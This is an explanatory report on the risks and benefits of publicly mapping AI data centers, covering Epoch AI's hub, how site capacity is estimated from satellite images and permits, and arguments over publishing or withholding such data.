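# Risks and benefits of publishing where AI data centers are and how large they are

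## What public maps of AI data centers show

An AI data center is a building or campus that houses the specialized chips companies use to train and run AI models, and the power supply and cooling those chips need. The largest can draw as much electricity as a mid-sized city. Since November 2025, a free online map has shown where many AI data centers are, roughly how much power and computing capacity they have, and often who owns them.

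Officials can use a public map of AI data centers to see which companies have the means to build the most capable AI systems, but competitors, spies and saboteurs can see the same map. Each reader gains only what they couldn't already find out elsewhere. A large cloud company may learn almost nothing new, while nearly everything on the map may be new to a legislator's aide.

### Compute, and why governments watch it

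AI compute is the processing capacity of the chips that train and run AI models. In training, a model adjusts itself as it processes enormous amounts of data. In inference, the finished model answers users' requests. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but there are a great many answers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reported that most AI compute goes to inference, and Amazon's cloud business said inference made up 90% of its own workload. A map of AI data centers therefore largely shows places that serve customers, and a big site on it may not be used for training at all.

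Frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many of them rent their compute, mostly from hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies that build data centers for themselves and for tenants. Outside China, three hyperscalers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the rental market. Because the owner of a data center and the company training a model in it are often different firms, it is harder to map which companies have how much compute.

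Regulators take an interest in compute because it is easier to monitor and control than the other ingredients of AI. Anyone can copy data and algorithms once they get out, but chips are physical objects. An inspector can count them and rate them by operations per second, and whoever holds them can deny a user access. Few firms can make them, and a single company manufactures the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Large installations are also easy to detect because they use so much power. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that has since become the standard unit for measuring AI compute. With eight chips to a server and 10.2 kilowatts per server, the cluster draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling.

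In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies with computing clusters above a certain size to tell the US government where the clusters were and how much computing power each one had. It did not require companies to publish this information, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

An owner could avoid detection by putting a data center underground or inside another industrial facility, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. A more serious limit is that finding the building does not reveal which models run inside it. Learning that requires the owner to monitor the machines and report on them.

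### The proposal on LessWrong

*mesaoptimizer's Shortform*, a thread of brief posts on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people concerned about AI risk, proposed an "EpochAI for compute oversight". This would be a website with an interactive map of "high risk" data centers around the world, meaning those able to train a current or next-generation leading model. The poster could find no single place that gave the number and location of such sites, and thought that the research institute Epoch AI paid more attention to models than to hardware. The post predates November 2025, when Epoch launched a map much like the one proposed.

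Clicking on a site would show which organizations and frontier labs have access to it, its effective computing speed, and how long it would take to train a leading model. The training time is the number of operations in the training run divided by the computing speed. For example, the Biden order required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit number format that Epoch uses for its comparisons, so 100,000 of them could perform about 2 × 10²⁰ per second and finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in a little under six days. No real run gets the full speed out of its chips. At a third of peak speed, the same run would take about two and a half weeks, which is why the proposal specified *effective* speed.

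The idea was meant to help policymakers and people working on AI safety judge what compute regulation could do and how much effort it deserved compared with other measures. mesaoptimizer acknowledged having little contact with policy people and posted the idea partly to find out whether it was worth building.

The rest of the debate depends on three conjectures in a short note at the end of the post. In the note, mesaoptimizer was unsure whether the map would have dual-use problems, meaning harmful uses as well as good ones, but guessed that data center builders and frontier labs "probably have a very good model" of where the world's compute is. The map would therefore, mesaoptimizer concluded, help regulators more than companies trying to choose the best places for their own training compute.

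The conclusion about regulators depends on the guess that AI labs already know the global picture. If they do, they learn little from a map, while regulators, who know less, learn a lot. This reasoning is sensible, but it compares only two groups of readers. What labs know about their rivals' data centers is not evidence of what a foreign agent or a lone saboteur knows, so the reasoning doesn't resolve mesaoptimizer's doubt about dual use.

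The replies were friendly. One commenter thought information about each site's security would be nice to have, but added in a footnote that nobody would want too many of those details on the open internet. This is the first hint in this discussion of partial release, which means publishing a resource without some of its fields.

Another commenter questioned whether a single campus is the right unit to measure. Companies can link several campuses by optical fiber and train one model across all of them, and the commenter's impression was that laying the fiber is much easier and cheaper than building power plants or moving several gigawatts over long distances. If so, a hyperscaler that can arrange about 1 gigawatt at each of several connected sites could train a model that needs 3 million chips and 6 gigawatts (about $100 billion of infrastructure), but other companies could not. The commenter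 offered this as a hypothesis and asked for someone to confirm or refute it. If it holds, a map that ranks campuses one at a time would understate what the hyperscalers can do, and a regulator who watched only the largest campuses could miss training spread across smaller ones.

### What Epoch AI built

Directories of data centers existed well before maps of AI data centers. Commercial ones such as Data Center Map list thousands of facilities of every kind, largely for customers who want to rent server space. They mix small server halls with large campuses and seldom estimate AI compute, so they are poor guides to the few very large sites that matter for this report. Sastry and colleagues cited an estimate that only around 140 data centers worldwide had a power capacity above 100 megawatts in 2023.

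Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development through data, already kept a database of GPU clusters (groups of linked AI chips), which now has over 500 entries and is based mainly on company disclosures and press reports. On November 4, 2025, its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* announced a more detailed open database of 13 large sites in the United States. Epoch's staff had checked the sites' capacity and construction progress against satellite images and building permits. Epoch said the database was for the public, researchers, policymakers and investors. The announcement did not discuss the security of the sites.

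Epoch's reason for making the map public resembles mesaoptimizer's guess about the labs. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch, told 404 Media for *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that insiders have a lot of proprietary data and many other people do not, so a public resource seemed like a good thing. The argument is fair. The people without proprietary data include journalists, academics and most legislators, but also people who mean harm and have no access to an intelligence service.

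Epoch AI's *AI Data Center Map* plots data centers as circles sized by compute. Each entry gives the site's power capacity, estimated compute, operator and construction timeline, along with satellite pictures. Epoch also estimates what each site cost to build.

- IT power is the electric power available to the computing equipment. Total facility power, which also covers cooling and other overheads, runs 20 to 50% higher.
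- An H100-equivalent is the amount of computing performance that one Nvidia H100 chip would supply. Epoch adds up the peak speed of all the AI chips at a site and divides by the peak speed of one H100, so that Google's or Amazon's own chips can stand on the same scale as Nvidia's.

The hub supplies about half of what mesaoptimizer wanted in the LessWrong proposal. It maps the sites and gives their theoretical peak speed, but not their effective speed. It does not label any site as high risk. Epoch picks sites mostly by computing capacity, and readers have to work out training times themselves.

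Public maps are weakest on who has access to each data center, which is the information regulators would depend on most. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *Methodology* that even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it or what portion they use, because the deals between AI companies and hyperscalers are often secret. Epoch therefore grades its entries for owners and users as confident, likely or speculative.

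"High risk" is hard to define because the threshold keeps rising. At the launch, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. It expected the most powerful site of 2026, Colossus 2, which Elon Musk's xAI was building, to reach 1.4 million. Only two planned sites, one of Meta's and one of Microsoft's, were on course for 5 million, and Epoch did not expect either to be complete before September 2027. A strict reading of mesaoptimizer's definition might therefore leave almost no sites on the map, though dozens would qualify if companies can train across linked campuses.

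### How much of the world the map covers

The 13 original sites held about 2.5 million H100-equivalents, which Epoch put at roughly 15% of the approximately 15 million that chip makers had delivered worldwide. By August 4, 2026, the hub had grown to 75 sites across North America, Europe and Asia, according to Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an index of its work on the subject, lists 86 sites with an estimated 44% of global AI compute as of September 16. In an undated but presumably later count, Epoch AI tracks 99 sites with a combined 20.4 gigawatts of total facility power, compared with New York City's peak demand of 11 gigawatts.

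As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the hub covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. The map could therefore be missing anywhere from 21% to 70% of that capacity. The estimate has risen two percentage points since September, which is too small a change to be meaningful given such a wide interval.

The share of the world's AI compute that these maps cover is uncertain partly because both the mapped compute and the world total are estimates. The compute at each site is inferred from its physical features, permits and likely chips. The world total is based on chip sales, which Epoch AI estimates from financial reports and analysts' estimates for five suppliers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei), according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

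Epoch AI's hub is more likely to omit older, smaller and Chinese sites. With some exceptions, Epoch limits it to sites that began operating in 2024 or later. Sites under 100 megawatts often go undetected, and Epoch warns that together they could hold a significant amount of compute. The largest gap is in China. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization that draws on Epoch's data, counts three Chinese sites among 86 and attributes this to what people can verify from open sources. In its older database of GPU clusters, Epoch publishes Chinese entries only in anonymized form. The hub is therefore a decent guide to large new American campuses for a US regulator, but it is nearly useless for comparing countries' total capacity. It does allow comparisons of single sites. For example, Epoch estimated in November 2026 that one of Huawei's AI data centers had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus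 2.

Entries also become outdated quickly. Epoch estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Companies also bring large campuses into service in stages, so an accurate figure can be badly out of date within months. Globaia discloses that it fills the gaps between two satellite observations with a straight line.

That reuse is possible because Epoch AI releases all its data under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons license that lets anyone copy, adapt and republish the data if they credit the source. The license doesn't cover the site photographs, which Epoch licenses commercially from satellite and aerial imagery companies. Creative Commons licenses are irrevocable, and people have already copied the data elsewhere. If Epoch later blurred a location or dropped a field, the older version would remain in circulation, so caution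 about a detail is most effective before it is first published.

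## How locations and capacities are estimated from public sources

Epoch AI publishes the method behind its map, and most of its sources are public. A reader with time, some money for satellite images and the ability to recognize industrial buildings could repeat much of the work. How much the map reveals therefore depends partly on how hard that work is and how accurate the results are.

### Finding a site

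Analysts usually read about a data center before they look for it in overhead imagery. Epoch AI's staff search company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other firms' databases. Stargate Abilene, a Texas campus where Oracle supplies computing capacity to OpenAI, was already in Epoch's older database of GPU clusters. The staff first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from a *New York Times* report.

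A report like that may name only a county. The analysts then scan satellite pictures of the area for large patches of freshly cleared land and examine the buildings on them. In Mississippi, they confirmed a site by comparing its buildings with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. When pictures aren't enough, they use AI tools to search for documents that give an address. A search for one company's site can also turn up others, as when they looked for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park and found new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

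From above, a data center looks a lot like a warehouse or a factory, but it has a lot of cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. A large building with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, which examines what satellite images can and cannot establish. A trained imagery analyst who had helped annotate images for Epoch's hub wrote the study, so it is a practitioner's assessment rather than an outside audit.

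The author doubts that satellite pictures are much use for finding data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic to pick out unless the analyst already knows roughly where to look. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), however, conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellite surveillance reliably detects sites above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Their evidence is a classifier, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that sorts pictures of buildings into data centers and others. It recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure rests on this single analysis. The detection rate also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings a program would mistake for data centers across a whole country.

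The two positions are compatible if recognizing a data center in a picture of the right place is much easier than finding the right place. That would also explain why Epoch, which usually begins with a tip, still misses many sites far larger than 10 megawatts.

### Pictures, permits and company statements

Once analysts know a data center's location, they can date the main stages of construction using free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites. Each pixel is ten meters wide, so land clearing and new roofs are visible but cooling fans are not. To count fans, Epoch AI needs images with pixels of 30 centimeters or less, which it buys from commercial suppliers. It also pays to have satellites take new ones. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of a recent high-resolution image at anywhere from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Many hobbyists couldn't afford that,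 but a company or a government could.

Permits can be more informative than pictures. Data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, and US operators normally need an air quality permit for them because diesel exhaust pollutes the air. Many local governments put these documents online. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the application often includes blueprints, the number of planned buildings, the address and the owner's name. Adding up the generators' capacities used to give a fair estimate of a site's peak demand, but this method is becoming less reliable because, according to Epoch AI, the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than they need at peak.

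Companies disclose a lot of this information themselves. Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus, gave the campus's power capacity and number of GPUs in its 2024 impact report. Elon Musk has posted about xAI's data centers on X. One grid operator also announces new large customers, many of which are data centers.

Telling whether a finished building is running takes more guesswork. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the hub's entry for a campus in Inner Mongolia, explains the reasoning for each date. The analysts treated one building as operational because its structure was complete and some of its cooling fans had colored smears in the satellite image. These smears appear when a blade moves while the satellite is recording different colors a moment apart. At another building, the analysts took cars parked out front as a further sign that it was running. They had earlier not counted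 that building as operational because a crane still stood over it and no water vapor was visible above its cooling towers.

The analysts had to make more assumptions about buildings that weren't yet running. When a local government announced a completion filing for one building, the analysts allowed three more months for installing the servers. For another building, with a reported capacity of 100,000 AI chips, they assumed that about 76% of the space would be filled, matching the reported occupancy rate for the surrounding development zone.

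### From cooling equipment to chips

Almost all the electricity that goes into a chip comes out as heat, so the size of a site's cooling system limits how much computing equipment it can run. Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor area it takes up. The first formula then gives the power available to the computing equipment:

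IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The division is necessary because power supplies and lighting also give off heat. Epoch multiplies IT power by a factor it calls peak power usage effectiveness to get total facility power. The default is 1.2 for hyperscalers, which tend to run efficient buildings, and 1.4 for everyone else.

The next step converts power into chips:

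Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and networking in the same server as the AI chips. IT overhead, which Epoch sets at 1.14, covers the rest of the computing equipment. For servers that don't use Nvidia chips, Epoch combines the two into a single factor of 1.74. A chip rated at 1,000 watts would account for 1,740 watts of IT power, so 100 megawatts of IT power could run about 57,000 of them.

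Finally, Epoch converts the chips to a common unit:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

The divisor is the peak speed of one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar measure for its dataset of about 500 systems, but warns that theoretical performance does not necessarily correspond to usefulness for large-scale training. Memory and software also matter, so a chip with a high peak speed may be awkward to train with.

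The formulas also need a chip type, which the analysts usually can't see. Sometimes the owner has disclosed it. Otherwise Epoch AI infers it from the chips the owner had recently acquired, allowing three months between sale and installation. For example, it assumes that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 holds Nvidia B200s.

Chips differ so much in computing per watt that the guess about which ones a site uses strongly affects the estimate of its computing capacity. In early November 2026, the hub listed Abilene at 824 megawatts of IT power and 1.019 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,240 per megawatt. It listed Huawei's Horinger campus at 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 480 per megawatt. Comparing the two by electricity alone would overstate Horinger's computing capacity relative to Abilene's by a factor of about two and a half.

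### How far off the figures are

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two fans each at one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, and its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The water flow stated in the building's permit implies a capacity of about 212 megawatts. In both cases where Epoch could obtain the true cooling capacity, its estimates were almost exactly right. In other cases, it compared the model's predictions with evidence such as a known number of chips, and they were between 77% and 118% of the reference value.

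These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch adjusted the model using the same reference data after finding larger errors. Based on manufacturers' specifications, a cooling unit's real capacity could also be half or twice what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it, although Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice. Overall, Epoch judges that its estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so a site listed in the hub at 500 megawatts probably has between about 360 and 700.

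When several kinds of evidence exist, Epoch compares them. For Abilene, it had six estimates of total facility power per building, some from direct reports and some from its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch chose 147 as the most trustworthy and consistent. *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, reports that Epoch put the cooling of four buildings at Horinger at 286 megawatts and checked this against the site's substation (304 megawatts) and backup generators (230 megawatts).

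The worst published error came from misidentifying cooling equipment. Epoch first applied its model for evaporative cooling towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistically high for a building of that size. The units were air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. Epoch caught the mistake because its analysts knew roughly what such a building could hold, but someone making this kind of estimate for the first time might have missed it.

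Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records mistakes that better measurement would not have prevented. Until April 2026, the hub had Abilene reaching 600 megawatts of IT power on April 1. Epoch moved that date to late May after a post by Oracle implied that only 200 megawatts were running on April 22. Epoch knew how large the buildings were, but for three weeks the hub overstated the running capacity by a factor of three.

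In the same month, an industry expert familiar with Meta's Prometheus project told Epoch that five of the buildings it had counted did not hold the AI chips it thought they did, and that a tent-like structure was not for AI. Epoch cut the site's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. More rooftop images probably wouldn't have revealed these errors.

Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) also lists a November 6 revision that reduced the estimate for Huawei's Wuhu campus from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents, while the power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts. Epoch had assumed that the site ran entirely on one recent Huawei chip. It changed this to a mix that included older Huawei chips and Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. A factor of 1.4 on power therefore understates the uncertainty about computing capacity, at least where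 the chip types are a guess.

### What satellite pictures established in two cases

The Federation of American Scientists tested how well satellite images could check companies' claims. Khazna, a data center developer in the United Arab Emirates, announced on October 15, 2024, that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt site in Ajman, and a free Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirmed this. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 showed that the foundations were unfinished, and the steel seemed to be nearing completion only around August. The federation acknowledged that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures."

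The schedule slipped as well. Khazna first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, although most data centers take 18 to 30 months to build. It later gave December 2026 as the date for the first phase. Free pictures were enough to show that the original date was off by more than a year.

The other case was Colossus, xAI's first large data center in Memphis. The study compared a new substation with one of similar size, whose capacity the local utility had published, and inferred that the new one could supply about 150 megawatts. This is a reconstruction, since the utility had already given the same figure, but it shows how one published number can be used to estimate others. The cooling model did worse. It estimated 200 to 500 megawatts for the site, which includes the published figure of 300 but is wide enough to include almost any plausible answer.

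Overhead images have also been used to check compliance with permits. According to the study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs from 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 showed 12, within its new permit for 15. The aerial photographs came from a specially commissioned flight, though the author thinks satellite images could also have revealed the extra turbines.

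The study's satellite images show only the outside of buildings, not the chips, server racks or cooling equipment installed indoors. Analysts can count cooling towers but cannot measure fan speed, so the figures describe capacity rather than actual use. Once a site is finished, the images may show little activity besides parked cars. A nearby substation may also serve a different customer.

Pictures taken during construction can partly make up for the roof hiding a hall's interior. They show the exposed foundations, from which the author suggests analysts might estimate how many rows of racks the finished hall will hold. An owner who covers a hall today cannot remove this evidence, because old pictures remain in archives.

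In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that satellite pictures reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power consumption. The study agrees about chips and claims only that analysts can verify construction and make broad estimates of capacity. The evidence from Wuhu suggests that this claim is about right.

### How long a training run would take

Anyone with these estimates can work out the training time that the LessWrong proposal wanted on its map:

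Training time = operations in the run ÷ (H100-equivalents × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × utilization)

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026. A site of that size would perform 2.77 × 10²¹ operations per second at full speed, or 1.11 × 10²¹ at an assumed utilization of 40%. At 40% utilization, it would finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the reporting threshold in the Biden order, in about 5.2 days.

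By early November 2026, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's capacity at 1.112 million H100-equivalents, which raises the estimated length of the run to 6.6 days. If the capacity estimate is off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the run would take between 4.7 and 9.2 days.

The assumed utilization can change the result more than the error in capacity does. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* assumed 80% utilization for training and 40 to 70% for inference to estimate China's demand for computing, but called these rates "quite contested." The table applies utilization rates of 40% and 80% to the original example.

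| Actual capacity of the site | Days at 40% utilization | Days at 80% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million H100-equivalents (estimate 1.4 times too high) | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| 1.4 million (estimate correct) | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 1.96 million (estimate 1.4 times too low) | 3.7 | 1.9 |

Estimates of training time also depend on the number format. Epoch AI assumes 8-bit arithmetic because, as far as it knows, most leading training runs use it. An H100 is about half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so a run in that format would take about twice as long.

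These differences are small for most policy purposes. Whether the run takes two days or nine, the site could finish it in well under a month, and a regulator who wanted to intervene would have to know about it beforehand. But the calculation assumes that the whole site works on one run. If the company used a tenth of its chips for training and the rest to serve customers, the 5.2 days would become 52. Nobody can tell from the outside how the chips are divided, so a training time on a public map would describe the most a site could do.

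### What stays hidden

The biggest remaining gap is in identifying tenants. The hub's entry for a campus in Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), describes the chips as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance," the company behind TikTok. Until October 30, the hub listed VNET, which runs the campus, as the chips' owner.

A wrong guess about the tenant can also distort the computing estimate, because Epoch infers the types of chips from the owner. Epoch named Meta as the speculative owner and user of the chips at a planned site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and on the same day cut the site's projected capacity from 3.67 million to 2.25 million H100-equivalents. It had changed the assumed mix of chips, and the power projection was not among the changes.

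Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard data centers, which have no obvious fans outside but can each house tens of thousands of Trainium chips, Amazon's own AI processors. Analysts need another source for these buildings, such as a permit or a company statement. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely and give off more heat.

Small sites are hard to identify because they can resemble ordinary buildings or equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten explain that a site with about 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-meter shipping container. Larger sites, up to about 100 megawatts, can be missing from the hub because no news report or existing database mentions them. These examples assume that nobody is trying to hide the site.

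Local governments in the United States also differ in which permit records they publish, and the differences are greater across countries. Without these records, analysts can still track a building once construction starts, but they can say little about what the owner plans to build next.

Company reports and press coverage alone give an incomplete picture. Pilz and colleagues built their dataset from such sources, using web searches and existing lists, and estimated that it captured only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. It did better on the systems that matter most to regulators, covering about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs.

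Adding up sites therefore cannot give a country's total, and the alternatives are rough. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, published two estimates of the compute available to China, one based on chip supplies and the other on demand for Chinese AI services. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the writers compared them only after finishing both. But the agreement depends on the demand estimate's assumption that 20% of the chips are in use at any moment. ChinaTalk considered anything from 10 to 30% plausible, which would put the demand estimate between 1.9 million and 5.6 million. It claims to be right only to within a factor of ten, mainly because outsiders don't know how many chips have been smuggled into China or how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad.

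## Three views: publish, withhold, or report in confidence

Outsiders can estimate a large data center's power capacity fairly well, but they know much less about its chips and tenants. People disagree about whether outsiders should publish what they find. Epoch AI wants an open map, and local campaigners and some security researchers want openness for their own reasons. Developers and cloud companies mostly keep their plans private for as long as they can. A third group wants governments to know far more about these sites but says less about what the public should see.

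People who hold these views rarely respond to one another. Those who favor openness write reports and essays about it, while the companies that favor secrecy mostly express their view through contracts.

### The case for publishing

When Epoch AI launched its hub, it complained that companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on sites whose true capacity and progress had "remained opaque." Company announcements don't always make clear when each stage of a big campus will start running. For example, Epoch didn't expect the first phase of Meta's Hyperion campus to open until January 2028 and could give no completion date. Mistaking a planned gigawatt for a finished one is an expensive error for an investor, since each gigawatt of total facility power costs roughly $30 billion.

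The Federation of American Scientists study concludes that nobody should rely on official schedules, permits or company publications alone. Its findings about Khazna's schedule and the turbines at Colossus support this. The author expects satellite pictures to help governments plan for strain on the electricity grid and residents check whether companies keep to their permits. States could also use them to check one another's promises under a future AI agreement, since they would be reluctant to trust a rival's word.

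The author also expects frontier labs to use satellite pictures to follow their competitors' construction, and counts this as a benefit. On LessWrong, mesaoptimizer had treated helping labs do this as a possible harm. So people can support publication but disagree about whether one of its main effects is good.

Another argument for publishing is fairness. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, sells companies a data center model that also relies on satellite images, and a free map gives similar knowledge to people who cannot pay for it. Patrick Quirk (2026), in *Everything Routes Through a Data Center*, makes a similar argument about the commercial marketplaces that broker server space. They let visitors browse tens of thousands of facilities but not download the list, although the operators have published most of what is on it. Quirk collected the records from five such sources and offers a free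 map of 18,110 data centers of every kind in 116 countries.

Quirk's main reason for publishing is resilience, meaning how well a system keeps working when part of it fails. He thinks nobody can judge a system's resilience until someone has listed its parts. He wants people to ask in public how operators secure these buildings, what happens when one fails, and which regions would lose service. The list already gives partial answers. For example, nearly half of the facilities are in the United States, and 141 of South America's roughly 217 are in Brazil. A ratings agency asked to use the data to study which industrial sites are exposed to heat and water shortages, a use Quirk hadn't foreseen.

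Local campaigners want to know who plans to build near them, and how much water and electricity the site will use, while they can still object. They often can't find out because officials have signed nondisclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that forbid them to share what a developer tells them. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* argues that these contracts make it harder for the public to make informed decisions, and asks local governments to ban them by ordinance. According to Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, residents of Shreveport, Louisiana, learned of a $12 billion Amazon investment only when the governor announced it. The deal included a proposal to sell the campuses up to five million gallons of water a day for cooling. Residents of Memphis learned about Colossus weeks before it began operating.

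Some officials also object to the secrecy. The news organization Spotlight PA (2026) found at least eight nondisclosure agreements that township, county and state officials in Pennsylvania had signed for data center projects. An elected official named High refused to sign one with a company called Talen because he took the request to mean "Will you not tell your constituents what you're about to do?" He learned months later that the project was a data center. The Texas Tribune reported that a developer sued Hood County, Texas, after officials rejected a concept plan because they had too little information about where the site would get its water. A Texas landowner named McCallister told the newspaper that developers "would be screaming it from the rooftops" if the project near the family's property were good for the community.

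Campaigners also distrust security as a reason for secrecy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported on a leaked police bulletin, marked for official use only, that included about three pages on threats to data centers. The newspaper could not verify the document. A critic it quoted called the bulletin an effort "to demonize community opposition" to the sites. Officials who see opponents of a data center as a threat may find it easier to refuse them information.

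The campaigners' case supports openness in general more than it supports a world map of AI compute. Residents of a town where a company is quietly buying land need to know about the project before construction starts. Epoch's hub often can't provide that information, because its analysts usually start from news that is already public. Local campaigners would probably gain more from a ban on NDAs than from the map.

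### The case for withholding

Published arguments for keeping the locations of AI data centers secret are hard to find, so the case for withholding has to draw on an older argument about lists, writing on data centers as military targets, and what companies do.

According to the argument from compilation, a list can be more dangerous than the separate facts on it. Every fact about a site may already be public: the generator permit in a county's files, the number of chips in a company report, the building in a satellite archive. A compiler finds these facts, matches them to sites, removes errors and measures every site on one scale. The finished list shows which sites matter most, which none of the original documents does. Without it, someone would have to find all the large sites and estimate the size of each before comparing them.

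Epoch AI's map closely fits this description. It shows at a glance which sites have the most computing capacity, and Epoch AI offers the whole dataset as a single download. Other people then add to the data. For example, Ungovr's *Data Center Data Sources* describes a tracker that combines Epoch AI's estimates with ownership data from Wikidata, the US environmental regulator's facility registry and enforcement history, and permit records. Each addition can be harmless on its own, but a reader can learn more from the combined file than from any one of its parts.

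Quirk's account of making his map is good evidence for the case against publishing, although he insists that nothing on it was secret. Cleaning the records took more hours than everything else combined. He found that 970 had no country, 1,708 American ones had no state, and 261 facilities in the Southern Hemisphere were listed in the Northern. He says the data is valuable because of this work, not because it is secret. Anyone who downloads the data avoids most of that work. Quirk also warns that many of his dots mark only a city, or even the middle of a country, so his map is a poor guide to individual buildings. Epoch's map is much more precise.

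After the attacks of September 11, 2001, some US federal agencies had similar fears and restricted public access to maps and overhead images because terrorists might use them against important sites. *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information* (Baker, Lachman and colleagues, 2004) describes how policymakers then struggled to tell sensitive information from the rest. Compilation makes their job harder, because an official who checks one document at a time may find nothing worth removing.

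The standard reply is that an attacker could compile the list too. After a US government list of nuclear sites became public in 2009, Steven Aftergood, who ran a project on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told The Washington Times (2009) that anyone who tried could compile such a list. He said that none of the sites was classified, that all had some security, and that the information belonged in the public domain.

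Aftergood's reply depends partly on nuclear sites being guarded. Someone who favors withholding could accept his point about those sites and still doubt that it applies to AI data centers, which were not built to the standards of a nuclear facility. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from IAPS, a policy institute that studies AI, concludes that AI data centers are not on track to be secure against advanced attacks by states. But much of that assessment concerns tampered components, electronic eavesdropping and the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A state able to do these things is unlikely to need a public map to find a data center.

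In an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College call data centers "key terrain," a military term for ground that gives an advantage to whoever holds it. They argue that the largest campuses might be worth attacking because they concentrate enormous economic and military value in a few places that cannot move. If much of an economy depended on a few dozen such campuses, defense planners would have to decide how to protect them from sabotage, cyberattacks and conventional strikes.

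The sites that train leading models hold model weights, proprietary algorithms and training data as well as expensive equipment, which the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls an "unprecedented concentration of value." Data centers have already been attacked, as when Iranian drones struck Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026. In a survey cited in American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026), 61% of professionals named physical security as a leading threat to US data centers, up from 40% in 2024.

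Someone who accepts all this could reasonably conclude that a public ranking of the sites is a bad idea, though the writers themselves don't. They ask for better defenses, security standards and money. Connor Martin writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that most data centers sit above ground and are hard to conceal, which suggests that secrecy would not protect them for long. The case for withholding the ranking is therefore stronger than the case for withholding the location of any one building.

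### How companies keep their plans quiet

Companies have kept data center sites secret for years. Quartz (2026) describes the usual method of buying land. The developer sets up a shell company, a legal entity with little or no business of its own, to keep the developer's name off the deal. An intermediary then approaches the landowners without saying who is paying. Before any public review, the buyer secures an option, which is the right to purchase the land later. Local officials who need to know more sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). One landowner was offered 35 times what the property had cost in 1988, but could learn who was paying only by signing an NDA.

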